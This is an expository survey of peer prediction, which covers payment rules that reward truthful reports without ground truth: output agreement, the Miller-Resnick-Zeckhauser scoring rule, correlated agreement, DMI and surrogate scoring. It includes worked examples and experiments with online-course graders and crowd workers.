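# Peer prediction at Harvard's EconCS group: eliciting truthful reports without ground truth

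## Scoring one answer against another when neither can be checked

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for collecting honest answers to questions whose answers can't be checked. The organizer asks several people the same question and pays each of them by a formula that compares their answer with someone else's. The difficulty is finding a formula under which honest answers earn the most. This problem arises with restaurant reviews, image labels, peer grades in online courses and forecasts about the distant future, because ground truth (an independent correct answer to check against) doesn't exist, is too expensive to obtain or arrives too late.

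Nolan Miller and Richard Zeckhauser, of Harvard's Kennedy School, and Paul Resnick, of the University of Michigan, named the method peer prediction. Much of the later theory came from Harvard's Economics and Computer Science (EconCS) group, where David Parkes and Yiling Chen worked with students and outside co-authors. Chen studied the limits of peer prediction with Bo Waggoner and Peter Zhang, both then at Harvard, and later designed a forecasting market with Siddarth Srinivasan of Harvard and Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Parkes worked with Jens Witkowski of the University of Freiburg on peer prediction for people who start with different beliefs. He also developed the correlated agreement mechanism, which scores people over several tasks at once, with Victor Shnayder (Harvard and the course platform edX), Arpit Agarwal (Indian Institute of Science) and Rafael Frongillo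 (University of Colorado).

Suppose two classmates in an online course with ten thousand students separately mark the same essay good or bad, and no instructor will ever read it. A careful reading takes twenty minutes that a grader would rather spend elsewhere, and a flat fee gives her no reason to open the file, since she collects it either way. The course staff would pay more for a careful and honest mark, but they can't see whether she read the essay, what she thought of it, or how good it is. They see only the two marks, so the payment can depend only on those.

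A grader's *signal* is what she privately concludes after making the effort to read. Her *report* is what she tells the staff, which may differ, and her strategy is the rule that takes her from signal to report. An *uninformed strategy* ignores the signal, such as marking everything "good" without reading it. A set of strategies, one per person, is an *equilibrium* if nobody gains by changing their own while the others keep theirs. Most guarantees in this field are that honesty is a grader's best strategy when the others are honest. These guarantees are limited because other sets of strategies can also be equilibria, and can pay better. The theory also assumes that graders care only about the payment and the effort, so it doesn't cover a grader who wants to help a friend.

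### Paying for agreement

The obvious rule, called output agreement, rewards both graders when their marks match. Its one famous success is the ESP game, in which two strangers see the same picture, type words and score when they both type the same one. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) reports that the game had produced labels for over a hundred million images.

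For essay marks the rule can fail badly. Suppose most essays are good, and the two graders' signals occur together with these probabilities:

| | Peer sees "good" | Peer sees "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader sees "good"** | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| **Grader sees "bad"** | 0.08 | 0.04 |

A grader who thinks the essay is bad is in the bottom row, which has a total probability of 0.12. The cell where her peer agrees accounts for 0.04 of that, so reporting "bad" earns her the fee one time in three, while reporting "good" earns it two times in three. She therefore reports "good", and the staff never hear about the bad essay. Similarly, an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller of spotless reputation still expects the next buyer to be happy, so a reward for agreement gives her a reason to keep quiet.

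When opinions are more balanced, honest reporting is an equilibrium under output agreement, but so is both people always saying "1". *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) uses an example in which both people see "1" with probability 0.40, both see "2" with probability 0.30, and each mixed case has probability 0.15. Someone who sees "1" expects an honest partner to match 73% of the time, and someone who sees "2" expects a match 67% of the time, so neither gains by lying. Honest partners match 70% of the time overall, but two people who always say "1" match every time without doing any work. Neither gains by switching to "2", because a "2" earns nothing against a partner who never says it.

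*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) proved that output agreement has an equilibrium in which people answer from common knowledge rather than report their own signals. Common knowledge is what both people know, what both know that the other knows, and so on. A birdwatcher who recognises a woodcock types "bird", because her partner may not recognise one. That is often good enough for everyday image labels, which partly explains the success of the ESP game. With expert opinions, though, it loses the specialist knowledge that makes them valuable.

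Players may not arrive at the common-knowledge answer. In one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, two players must name the likelier of two shapes, a star or a triangle. The answer is the star in state A (probability 0.40) and the triangle in states B (0.35) and C (0.25). Player one can tell only whether the state is A, and player two can tell only whether it is C. Suppose player two starts out honest. She says "triangle" in C and "star" otherwise, since A is a little likelier than B. When player one learns that the state is not A, he is certain that the answer is the triangle. But he also thinks there is a 58% chance that the state is B, where player two will say "star", so he says "star" too. He now says "star" in every state, so her best response is to do the same. In state C, both say "star" even though both know that the answer is the triangle. When the question asks for an average instead,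 a suitable payment makes the same back-and-forth reasoning settle on the common-knowledge answer.

### Turning a report into a forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) offers a scoring rule to keep the grader from hiding her low opinion. The rule rewards a report for how well it predicts the other report, rather than for matching it.

Peer prediction rests on an older tool, the proper scoring rule, which grades a probability forecast against what then happens. A forecaster expects the highest score when she states her real belief. The simplest version is the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual event. If she believes in rain with probability p and announces q, her expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is largest at q = p. Quadratic and spherical versions have the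 same property.

The grader never has to state a probability. She gives her mark, and the staff work out from the table of joint probabilities what someone with that signal ought to expect of her peer. A mark of "bad" becomes the forecast "one third bad, two thirds good". A mark of "good" becomes "1/11 bad, 10/11 good". The staff then score that forecast against the peer's actual mark:

| | Peer reports "good" | Peer reports "bad" |
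|---|---|---|
| **Grader reports "good"** | ln(10/11) ≈ −0.10 | ln(1/11) ≈ −2.40 |
| **Grader reports "bad"** | ln(2/3) ≈ −0.41 | ln(1/3) ≈ −1.10 |

A grader who saw "bad" still thinks there is a two-thirds chance that her peer will say "good". If she reports honestly, she scores −0.41 when the peer says "good" and −1.10 when the peer says "bad", for an expected score of about −0.64. If she lies, those scores become −0.10 and −2.40, and her expected score falls to about −0.86. Honesty has the higher expected score because lying gains her only 0.31 if the peer says "good" and loses her 1.30 if the peer says "bad". The argument requires only that different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer, a condition that Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance.

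Graders won't work for negative payments, but the staff can add a constant to every payment without changing which strategy has the highest expected payment. Multiplying every payment by a positive number also preserves that ranking, and a large enough multiplier widens the gaps enough to cover the cost of effort. Miller and colleagues proved that such a multiplier always exists. In the essay example, a grader who marks "good" without reading expects −0.372, and one who reads and reports honestly expects −0.344. The gap is 0.027, so compensating her for a dollar's worth of effort takes a multiplier of about 37. The best and worst payments for a single essay then differ by about 85 dollars. Averaging her score over several peers would reduce that spread somewhat. With at least three graders, the staff can also balance the budget by charging each grader's score to someone whose reports don't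 affect it.

The table is the harder requirement. The graders must share a common prior, meaning one probability distribution over everybody's signals, and the staff must know it. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating it from past ratings. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), Witkowski and Parkes object that if people rated honestly in the past without an incentive, there was no problem to fix, and if they rated dishonestly, their ratings are the wrong data to learn from. The objection seems right wherever the earlier raters faced the same temptations, but estimating the prior from essays that instructors had marked themselves would avoid it.

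Truthful reporting may also not be the best strategy for a reviewer who has private knowledge beyond her signal. An economist on a mixed review panel, for example, may have a fair idea of what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the scoring formula doesn't account for that knowledge, she can sometimes score higher by shading her report towards their view. Miller and colleagues suggest asking her to rate the proposal separately from each discipline's standpoint, so that she can report this extra knowledge.

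### Doing without a known prior

Without the table, a mechanism can ask people for their expectations directly. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) has each respondent give an answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores highly if it turns out to be more common than the crowd predicted, even if it isn't the most common. The essay example shows how this helps someone with a minority view. A grader who saw "bad" expects a third of a large crowd to have seen the same. But she expects the crowd's average prediction to be only about 17%, because the third who agree with her will predict 33% and the rest will predict 9%. She therefore expects "bad" to be more common than predicted and "good" to be less common, so she reports "bad".

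The staff no longer need to know the prior, but the respondents must still share one. There must also be many respondents, and Zhang and Chen (2014) point out in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* that the number required depends on the prior, which the staff don't know. Witkowski and Parkes built a "robust" version that works with three or more people when signals have two values.

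Their design without a common prior lets each person hold private beliefs about the odds by asking for a forecast both before and after the experience. When a camera buyer orders, she states the probability that another buyer will be satisfied, say 0.59. After using the camera, she lowers it to 0.34. The site infers from the drop that she was disappointed. It then scores both of her forecasts against the direction in which another buyer's opinion moved. Under the quadratic rule, she earns a total of 1.54 points if that buyer's opinion also fell and 1.40 if it rose. Her score depends on her two forecasts and the other buyer's change of opinion, not on what the site infers about her, so she has no reason to misreport either forecast.

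A second version replaces the later forecast with a simple "good" or "bad", provided the designer knows a minimum amount by which a signal shifts opinion. Both versions handle only two-valued signals, and both require the site to ask for a forecast before the experience. A paper's reviewer could give this forecast after seeing only the title and abstract. A grading app could ask for it after the grader reads an essay's opening lines, but this would add a second question for every essay.

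Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, bring the common prior back but get a pooled forecast in return. An ordinary prediction market pays people for forecasts once the outcome is known. In theirs the outcome may never be known. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and state a probability. After each one the market closes with a small fixed chance, and the last forecast then stands in for the truth. Someone who moved the market from p to q, when the last forecast is r, earns

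r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Moving it from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.17 if the last forecast is 0.8, and loses 0.17 if it is 0.4.

The market is vulnerable to manipulation because the last forecaster has read everyone else's forecasts. Confident agreement pays more than hesitant agreement, so an early forecaster has an incentive to exaggerate to sway later ones. To counter this, the last k forecasters receive a flat fee, so at least k people with their own information forecast after anyone whose pay depends on the last forecast. Their information offsets any exaggeration by that person. Because the closing time is random, no forecaster knows whether she is among the last k. With a 2% chance of closing after each forecast and k = 10, the market has fifty forecasters on average, and each has an 82% chance of a payment that depends on her accuracy.

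The proof relies on two strong assumptions, that forecasters' signals are independent once the true answer is fixed and that each signal carries some minimum of information. Ten forecasters who privately consulted the same source do not add ten pieces of information, so k of them may do little to dilute an earlier report's influence. Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to later work and called them the most important next step.

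### What a single question cannot guarantee

All of these designs assume something about what people know, and Waggoner and Chen proved in 2013 that this is unavoidable. No payment rule can make honesty strictly best in every case unless the payments depend on how people's information is related. Their proof uses an expert among novices, such as a grader who can tell a sound argument from a subtly broken one when her peers cannot. Her peers' reports are the same either way, so whatever report pays her best for a sound essay also pays her best for a broken one. In one of the two cases, a dishonest report therefore pays her at least as well as the honest one.

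Zhang and Chen proved that even a designer who knows the prior cannot elicit truthful reports when two signals leave a person with identical beliefs about everyone else's signals. In all other cases, a generalised form of the method of Miller and colleagues works. Zhang and Chen also gave a rule that doesn't require knowing the prior and works under a slightly stricter condition. This limit matters most for specialists. If only one reader would notice a flaw, and noticing it doesn't change what she expects from others, no payment that depends on reports alone can give her an incentive to report it.

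Waggoner and Chen showed that any rule with a finite list of possible reports has an uninformative equilibrium, in which nobody uses their signal. If everyone ignores their signals, they are playing an ordinary finite game with known payoffs, and every such game has an equilibrium. These equilibria are a problem when they pay more than honesty does. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proved in 2005, as Shnayder and colleagues report, that with two people and one two-valued question, some uninformative equilibrium always pays more than honesty.

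The essay table shows that the problem remains after the repair. Under the logarithmic rule, two honest graders expect −0.34 each, while two who always write "good" get −0.10 every time. When one person's signal makes the same signal more likely for the other, honesty can be the best reply only if matching the peer's report scores higher than missing it, whichever report the peer gives. Turning every mismatch into a match therefore raises the expected score, and it rises at least as much if both graders always give whichever answer scores higher when matched.

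Miller and colleagues foresaw collusion and proposed choosing each person's peer at random after the reports are in and having an outside expert investigate suspicious patterns. Random pairing makes private deals harder to arrange, but it does little to stop everyone from always saying "good", since people can do that without a deal if they expect others to do the same. Designers have more options when more people take part. Jurca and Faltings used three peers in 2009 to remove equilibria in which everyone settles on fixed answers, and in the self-resolving market a crowd that only repeats the current forecast earns zero. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how often real participants fall into such patterns. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed another solution for two-valued signals, which scores each person on several tasks together.

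## The correlated agreement mechanism

Two graders who mark every essay "good" always agree, even when their marks are for different essays. Honest graders agree more often on the same essay than on different essays, because they are reacting to the same writing. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses this difference in its multi-task mechanism for two-valued signals.

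In a simple version, Alice and Bob both mark essays A, B and C. The staff then randomly choose one essay, say A, as the bonus task and use the other two as penalty tasks. Alice and Bob each gain a point if their marks for A match, and each lose a point if Alice's mark for B matches Bob's mark for C. If they both always write "good", they each score zero. Alice and Bob can't save their effort for the bonus essay, because they don't know which one it will be.

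The rule also encourages graders to report the rare bad essay. In the earlier example, a grader who saw "bad" expected her peer to agree only a third of the time, so output agreement led her to write "good". Her peer writes "bad" for only 12% of essays overall. Her mark is as likely to count towards the penalty as towards the bonus, so she compares the chance that her peer gives this essay the same mark with the chance that her peer gives that mark to essays in general. Writing "bad" gives her 1/3 − 0.12 = +0.21, while writing "good" gives her 2/3 − 0.88 = −0.21.

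### The Delta matrix

The analysis by Shnayder and colleagues puts these differences in a table called the Delta matrix. For each pair of signals i and j, its entry is

Δ(i, j) = P(i and j together) − P(i) × P(j),

which is the probability that the two signals occur together minus the probability if they were independent. The balanced example used for output agreement had joint probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30. Each person sees "1" 55% of the time, so the first entry is 0.40 − 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.0975. The other matching entry is also 0.0975, and the two mixed entries are −0.0975.

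The expected payment is the sum of the entries for all signal pairs that lead to matching reports. People who report honestly match on the two diagonal entries, so their expected payment is 0.195.

Every row of the matrix sums to zero. The joint probabilities in row i add up to P(i), and so do the products P(i) × P(j), because the P(j) add up to one. The columns sum to zero for the same reason. If Bob always says "1", Alice's report for a given signal gets the same score whatever Bob saw. Every entry in that signal's row is therefore multiplied by the same number, so the row still sums to zero. An uninformed strategy therefore has an expected score of zero, whatever the other person does.

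Dasgupta and Ghosh assumed that a person who makes no effort is right half the time, and that people differ in how accurate they are when they try. They proved that full effort and honesty form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. This equilibrium is essentially the only one if each task has any chance of having a trusted grader who is honest and right more than half the time. Since honest work earns a positive amount and guessing earns nothing, multiplying the payments by a large enough number again covers the cost of effort.

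### Why matching fails with three grades

With more than two signals, the same rule can reward people for blurring them together. Suppose graders use three grades, with these joint probabilities:

| | Peer sees low | Peer sees middle | Peer sees high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader sees low** | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| **Grader sees middle** | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| **Grader sees high** | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

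The grades have overall probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, which gives this Delta matrix:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| **Middle** | +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| **High** | −0.07 | −0.06 | +0.13 |

Honest graders earn the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.13 = 0.22. If both write "low" whenever they see low or middle, they also earn the two entries of 0.02, for a total of 0.26. Neither grader gains by returning to honest reports while the other doesn't, because "middle" never matches the report of a peer who doesn't use that grade. With these reports, the staff can't tell weak essays from average ones.

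A mechanism is *strongly truthful* if agents earn more when everyone reports honestly than under any other joint strategy, except a shared relabelling of the signals. No rule that only compares reports can exclude the relabelling, because if both graders write "low" for high and "high" for low, their marks still match whenever they did before. Shnayder and colleagues proved that the matching rule is strongly truthful if signals are what they call categorical, meaning that seeing any signal makes every other signal less likely for the peer. When the Delta matrix is symmetric, as it is here, the rule is strongly truthful only if the signals are categorical.

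Asking whether an animal in a photo swims, flies or walks probably produces categorical signals. Labels such as "ape" and "monkey" probably don't, because when one person sees an ape, the next is more likely to say "monkey". Grades have the same problem, and neighbouring grades tend to occur together in real peer grading.

### Paying for correlated answers

The correlated agreement (CA) mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues keeps the bonus and the penalty but changes what counts as a match. Two reports score 1 if their Delta entry is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example, "low" and "middle" now match. Honest graders collect all five positive entries and earn 0.26, which they could previously earn only by merging. The staff need to know which entries are positive, but not how large they are.

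CA is *informed truthful*, meaning that no joint strategy pays more than honesty by everyone, and any joint strategy in which someone is uninformed pays strictly less. Whatever fixed strategies two people use, each pair of signals gets a score of 0 or 1, and the expected payment is the sum of the Delta entries that score 1. This sum is largest when it includes every positive entry and no negative one, which is what honest reporting gives. The honest payment is above zero whenever the signals are correlated, while an uninformed strategy earns zero because each row and column of Delta sums to zero. Random strategies don't change the result, because they only average over fixed ones.

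Merging low and middle still earns 0.26 under CA, the same as honest reporting. The two grades have identical rows in the score table because each counts as a match with low and middle but not with high. Shnayder and colleagues call such signals clustered.

CA is strongly truthful on a five-grade scale where each grade matches only itself and its neighbours, because no two rows are the same. Grade 1 matches 1 and 2, while grade 2 matches 1, 2 and 3. If both graders report 1 whenever they see 1 or 2, they lose the bonus when one sees 2 and the other sees 3. If they both report 2 instead, they score a match when one sees 1 and the other sees 3, which happens less often than chance.

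Shnayder and colleagues consider the tie harmless because someone who has already formed an opinion gains nothing by misreporting it. That is convincing if a single reading reveals the exact grade, but CA pays nothing extra for a second reading if one is needed to tell a low essay from a middle one.

No other score table based only on the signs would remove the tie. Shnayder and colleagues proved that if no Delta entry is exactly zero, CA is strongly truthful whenever any mechanism in this family that uses only the signs is strongly truthful. In the three-grade example, swapping the low and middle rows of the Delta matrix leaves the signs unchanged, so the designer would have to use the same scores for both matrices. With the new matrix, honesty earns what one grader's swapping "low" and "middle" earned with the original, and that swap earns what honesty did, so no such table can make honesty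 strictly better in both cases.

Sometimes no score table is strongly truthful, even when the exact probabilities are known. If the joint rows change slightly, to (0.14, 0.11, 0.05), (0.11, 0.14, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.30), low and middle become interchangeable. A score table can then stop one grader from swapping them only if the scores for low–low and middle–middle add up to more than the scores for the two mixed pairs. But both graders could also merge the two grades, either into "low" or into "middle". The average payment from these two merges exceeds the honest payment by 0.02 times the difference between those two sums, so at least one of the merges pays more than honest reporting.

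### Learning the signs from the reports

If the staff don't know the signs, they can estimate them from the reports:

1. Each grader marks many essays, and the staff randomly split the essays into halves A and B.
2. In each half, the staff count how often each pair of grades occurs together on the same essay. They count how often each grade occurs overall on separate essays, so that the two estimates are independent.
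3. They subtract the products of the overall frequencies from the joint frequencies, which gives an estimated Delta matrix for each half.
4. They score half A using the signs from half B, and half B using the signs from half A.

Because of the crossover, a grader's marks in one half don't affect the table that scores them. They do affect the table for the other half, so graders could try to distort it, but they wouldn't gain much. Even if graders could choose the table outright, every signal pair would still score 0 or 1, so the total could not exceed the sum of the positive entries. Honest reports already lead to a table that comes close to this maximum.

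Shnayder and colleagues proved that, for n signals, on the order of n³ log(1/δ)/ε² tasks are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that no joint strategy pays more than ε above honesty and that uninformed strategies pay strictly less than honesty. For three grades, a 95% probability and an ε of 0.026 (a tenth of the honest payment in the example), the formula gives about 120,000 tasks, leaving out its unspecified constant. The bound is cautious because the proof relies on estimating the whole matrix, while the mechanism uses only the signs of the entries, and a wrong sign on a tiny entry has little effect on incentives. Still, two students would never mark that many essays, so the staff would have to pool reports from many graders.

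Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, reduced the number of tasks needed, in some cases exponentially. They learn a scoring function that distinguishes pairs of reports on the same task from pairs on different tasks. Honest graders earn more when the function does this well, so they have no reason to sabotage it. The method is approximately strongly truthful and also works for continuous signals such as commute times. They also point out that CA itself needs only two tasks, rather than three, when the signs are known.

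### What the guarantees assume

The tasks must be similar and independent, so that the penalty tasks show how often two people would agree by chance. Comparisons between pairs of items may not be independent, since the same item can appear in several pairs.

Each person must also see the tasks in a separately shuffled order. Suppose Alice and Bob get the same four essays in the same order, and both write "good, bad, good, bad" without reading. They always match on the bonus task but match only a third of the time on two different essays, so they earn 0.67 under the matching rule. If good and bad essays were equally common and honest graders never disagreed, they would earn only 0.50 by reporting honestly. Shuffling reduces the pattern's expected payment to zero.

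People's satisfaction must rise in proportion to their score, which rules out a prize for the top scorer because it would reward gambling on an unusually high score. The same pairs of signals must also be positively correlated for every two people the staff compare. Graders can differ in accuracy, and they don't need to know any probabilities as long as they trust that the signs of the correlations are right. The theory also leaves out easier features that graders could agree on, such as an essay's length.

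A less obvious assumption is that people's impressions are as coarse as the grades they can give. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models an impression as a point on a continuous scale, the sum of the essay's quality and personal noise, both following a bell curve. The teacher announces a cut-off above which an essay counts as "high". If the cut-off is 0.1, a grader whose impression is 0.11 sees only a 48% chance that her peer's is above it, so under output agreement she writes "low". As others just above the cut-off do the same, the effective cut-off rises until everyone writes "low".

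Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, the cut-off instead drifts to the middle of the scale. Graders still use their impressions, but they end up failing half the essays whatever standard the teacher wanted. Frongillo and colleagues found that CA is just as inflexible with more grades. They propose collecting finer grades than the teacher needs and combining them afterwards. In one four-grade version of CA, the cut-offs settle near −0.73, 0 and 0.73, and the teacher can use any of these three as the pass mark, but no other value.

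### From matching reports to measuring accuracy

A second task helps because it gives evidence of how often Bob usually says "bad". Suppose Alice thinks there is a one-third chance that he will say it about the essay she has just read. She has probably seen a bad essay if he says "bad" 12% of the time overall, but a good one if he says it half the time. A single-task rule whose designer doesn't know the usual rate must treat these two cases alike. With several tasks, the rule can use that rate to set how likely Alice must think a "bad" report from Bob is before "bad" becomes her better report.

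*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) shows that a rule that scores each report separately can make honesty strictly the best reply to an honest peer if and only if two conditions hold. For any given distribution of the peer's reports, flat boundaries must separate the beliefs that lead to different honest reports. The position of those boundaries must also depend linearly on the peer's reports on the other tasks. CA meets both conditions when no two rows or columns of its score table are identical.

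All these rules reward correlation with a peer, which isn't the same as accuracy. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) try to give forecasters the scores they would have received if the ground truth were known. They use a randomly chosen peer's report in place of the outcome and correct for the peer's errors.

Suppose the stand-in is wrong 20% of the time in either direction, and a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance. Under a quadratic rule, she should score 0.99 if the event happens and 0.19 if it doesn't. The corrected rule gives her 1.257 when the stand-in indicates that the event happened and −0.077 when it indicates that it didn't. Her expected score is then 0.8 × 1.257 − 0.2 × 0.077 = 0.99 if the event really happened, and 0.2 × 1.257 − 0.8 × 0.077 = 0.19 if it didn't. The errors cancel on average, though a single score may be far off.

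The organizer estimates the error rates from forecasts across many tasks. This requires the same independence between forecasters as the self-resolving market, so a rumour that misled everyone would make the correction unreliable. The organizer must also know whether more than half of the events come true, because otherwise a crowd that inverted every forecast would look like an honest one. Under these conditions, and if each person uses the same strategy on every task, honesty is the best strategy even if others are dishonest. On 14 datasets of human forecasts, Liu and colleagues found that their scores reflected true accuracy better than other peer prediction methods did.

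Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Data Reliability Scoring*, use a similar idea to rate whole datasets. For example, a hospital's reported diagnoses can be compared with cheap blood tests related to the disease. Their score represents the test results for each reported diagnosis as a vector and measures how distinct these vectors are by the volume they span. Random mislabelling makes the vectors more alike and shrinks the volume. Up to scaling, this is the only score that ranks datasets the same way whichever informative test is used. But no score can always rank datasets by their number of errors, even when at least half the entries for each true value are correct.

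### How few tasks are enough

CA needs few tasks only when someone supplies the signs. The determinant mutual information (DMI) mechanism, which Yuqing Kong introduced in 2020, doesn't need the signs. With two-valued signals, each person answers four tasks. The staff tally the pairs of reports from two tasks in one table and those from the other two in a second table, then multiply the tables' determinants. Each determinant is the product of the two matching counts minus the product of the two mixed counts.

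The expected payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of the matrix of true probabilities. In the balanced example, that square is (0.40 × 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.15)² ≈ 0.0095. Misreporting multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1, so it cannot increase the square.

In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) asked whether fewer tasks would be enough. They considered payments whose average is zero for unrelated reports and never rises when someone garbles their signals, whatever the probabilities. With three or fewer tasks, the average payment must always be zero. With four or five tasks and two-valued reports, every such payment is a rescaled version of DMI, while with six there are others. If the number of tasks can vary at random, a rule based on the quadratic score needs fewer than three tasks on average.

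*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) proves that 2n tasks are necessary and sufficient for n possible signals, so five-star ratings require ten tasks. If one person gives five-star ratings and the other gives only a thumbs up or down, the five-star rater must earn zero on average, however many tasks they share. CA can work with two tasks because it uses known signs of the correlations between signals and offers a weaker guarantee.

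DMI's stronger guarantee can come with weak incentives. In the three-grade example, honest graders would earn about one five-hundredth of what they would earn if they agreed perfectly and the three grades were equally common. Under CA, the share would be 39%.

DMI is also vulnerable when people see all their tasks before answering. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, proved that honesty remains a best reply if everyone else applies the same strategy to each task separately. But two people who both write "good, bad, good, bad" earn 1, while honest people who always agree earn 1/4 on average if essays are equally likely to be good or bad. As with the matching rule, shuffling the order separately for each person makes this pattern worthless.

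## Tests with online-course graders, crowd workers and forecasters

Evidence on peer prediction in practice comes from marks students already give each other, simulations built on those marks, and experiments with paid participants. Only the experiments, which are few, show how people respond to the payments.

### Marks from real courses

Shnayder and colleagues compared their theory with data from a large provider of massive open online courses (MOOCs). They used 325,523 peer assessments from 17 courses, covering 104 questions, to estimate a Delta matrix for each question. One question, for example, asked students to rate a classmate's writing style from 0 (hardly any style) to 2 (strong and flowing).

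The matching rule can keep graders from merging grades only when signals are categorical. About a third of the three-grade questions met that condition, and none of the questions with four or five grades did. In roughly half of all the questions, some grades were clustered, so CA would have paid as much for merging them as for reporting them honestly.

These estimates come from marks that students gave without being scored on their marking. If a random fifth of the marks ignored the essay, every entry in the Delta matrix would shrink to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its size but keep its sign, and both results depend only on the signs. A habit that still depends on the essay, such as softening low marks, could change the signs. Some questions also had little more than 100 submissions, so small entries may have the wrong sign by chance.

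### Simulated graders

Even if honesty is an equilibrium, people may never reach it. In *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes simulated graders who gradually switch to strategies that pay better. The share x of graders using a strategy grows at a rate of x times the difference between that strategy's payment and the average payment. Besides honesty, the strategies included always giving the same grade, merging neighbouring grades, and marking one grade too high or too low. For each of the 104 MOOC questions, they tried 100 random starting mixes of strategies and counted how many ended with everyone honest.

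Output agreement and the scoring rule of Miller and colleagues did poorly. In some runs under output agreement, all the graders ended up giving the same grade even though at least half started out honest. The matching rule's results varied widely between questions. CA was the most reliable rule for courses in which three to five students mark each essay. The logarithmic peer truth serum did well only when a very large number of people marked each essay.

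CA's result depends partly on how the simulation handled ties between honesty and merging clustered grades. The researchers broke these ties in favour of honesty by subtracting a tiny amount from the payoff of any dishonest strategy that uses the signal, although merging may save a grader effort.

The simulated graders also responded to average payments, but a real student sees only a few scores, which depend partly on luck. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, studied this variation by simulating several mechanisms on three million peer assessments from edX. Rewards varied less under CA than under the other mechanisms, but graders gained relatively little from effort under all of them because peers often disagreed.

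Disagreement between graders weakens the incentive for honest work under CA. Suppose good and bad essays are equally common. If each grader judges 90% of them correctly, two graders agree on the same essay 82% of the time and on different essays 50% of the time, so honest work earns the difference, 0.32. If each judges only 70% correctly, they agree on the same essay 58% of the time, and honest work earns 0.08. The staff would have to quadruple the rewards to restore the incentive, which would also quadruple the random variation in them. That is harder in a course, where the reward is usually a small part of the final grade.

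### Do better graders get better scores?

A rule under which honest reporting earns the highest score on average can still give a careful grader a bad score because of an unlucky pairing. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) tested how well the scores from twelve rules tracked the accuracy of each grader's marks, a property they call measurement integrity. They simulated classes of 500 honest students with different biases and levels of effort, who each marked four submissions per assignment from 0 to 10. They also used about 10,900 real peer grades from an algorithms course at Northwestern University.

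A simple rule that penalises a grader's squared distance from the average mark did very well, as did a version that adjusts for each grader's estimated bias and reliability. Output agreement was also among the top five in both the simulated and the real data, but CA was not, probably because it can give the same score to an exact match and a near miss, or to marks that are four and eight points off.

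The rules that tracked accuracy best were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. Burrell and Schoenebeck got the best compromise by adding a statistical model of the graders to some of the rules. The results on real data need some caution because the "true" grades came partly from an algorithm that used the peer grades, which may have favoured rules that reward closeness to the average.

### Paying people to play

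*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on how people respond to a peer prediction mechanism. The 1,988 players, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, took part in 861 games.

In each round, the players are a group of children who visit one of two types of house, chosen with equal probability. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise give out gummy bears. Each player secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays the players by comparing their claims. Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of each other's past claims. Each player earned a dollar plus her average payment per round.

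The researchers tried four payment rules and inferred the players' strategies from the sweets they received and the claims they made:

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended with everyone making the same claim | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Matching on M&M's pays most** | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
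| **2. Both matches pay the same** | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| **3. Identical claims are not an equilibrium** | $0.90 | $0.80 | Not an equilibrium | None |
| **4. Identical claims pay very little** | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

Gao and colleagues had hoped that the second rule would make coordination harder, since neither claim paid more. But gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets, and many groups settled on claiming them. The third and fourth rules, based on Jurca and Faltings's work, largely stopped players from all making the same claim but did not make them honest. Under the third, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random.

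A comparison group received a flat 90 cents per round, and two-thirds of these players told the truth throughout. Gao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction may do harm when honest reporting takes about as much effort as strategic reporting. Players in this game saw their sweets without any effort, so the result is weak evidence of how a grader who has to spend twenty minutes reading an essay would behave. The flat-fee players also played alone, so the groups differed in both the payment and the presence of other players.

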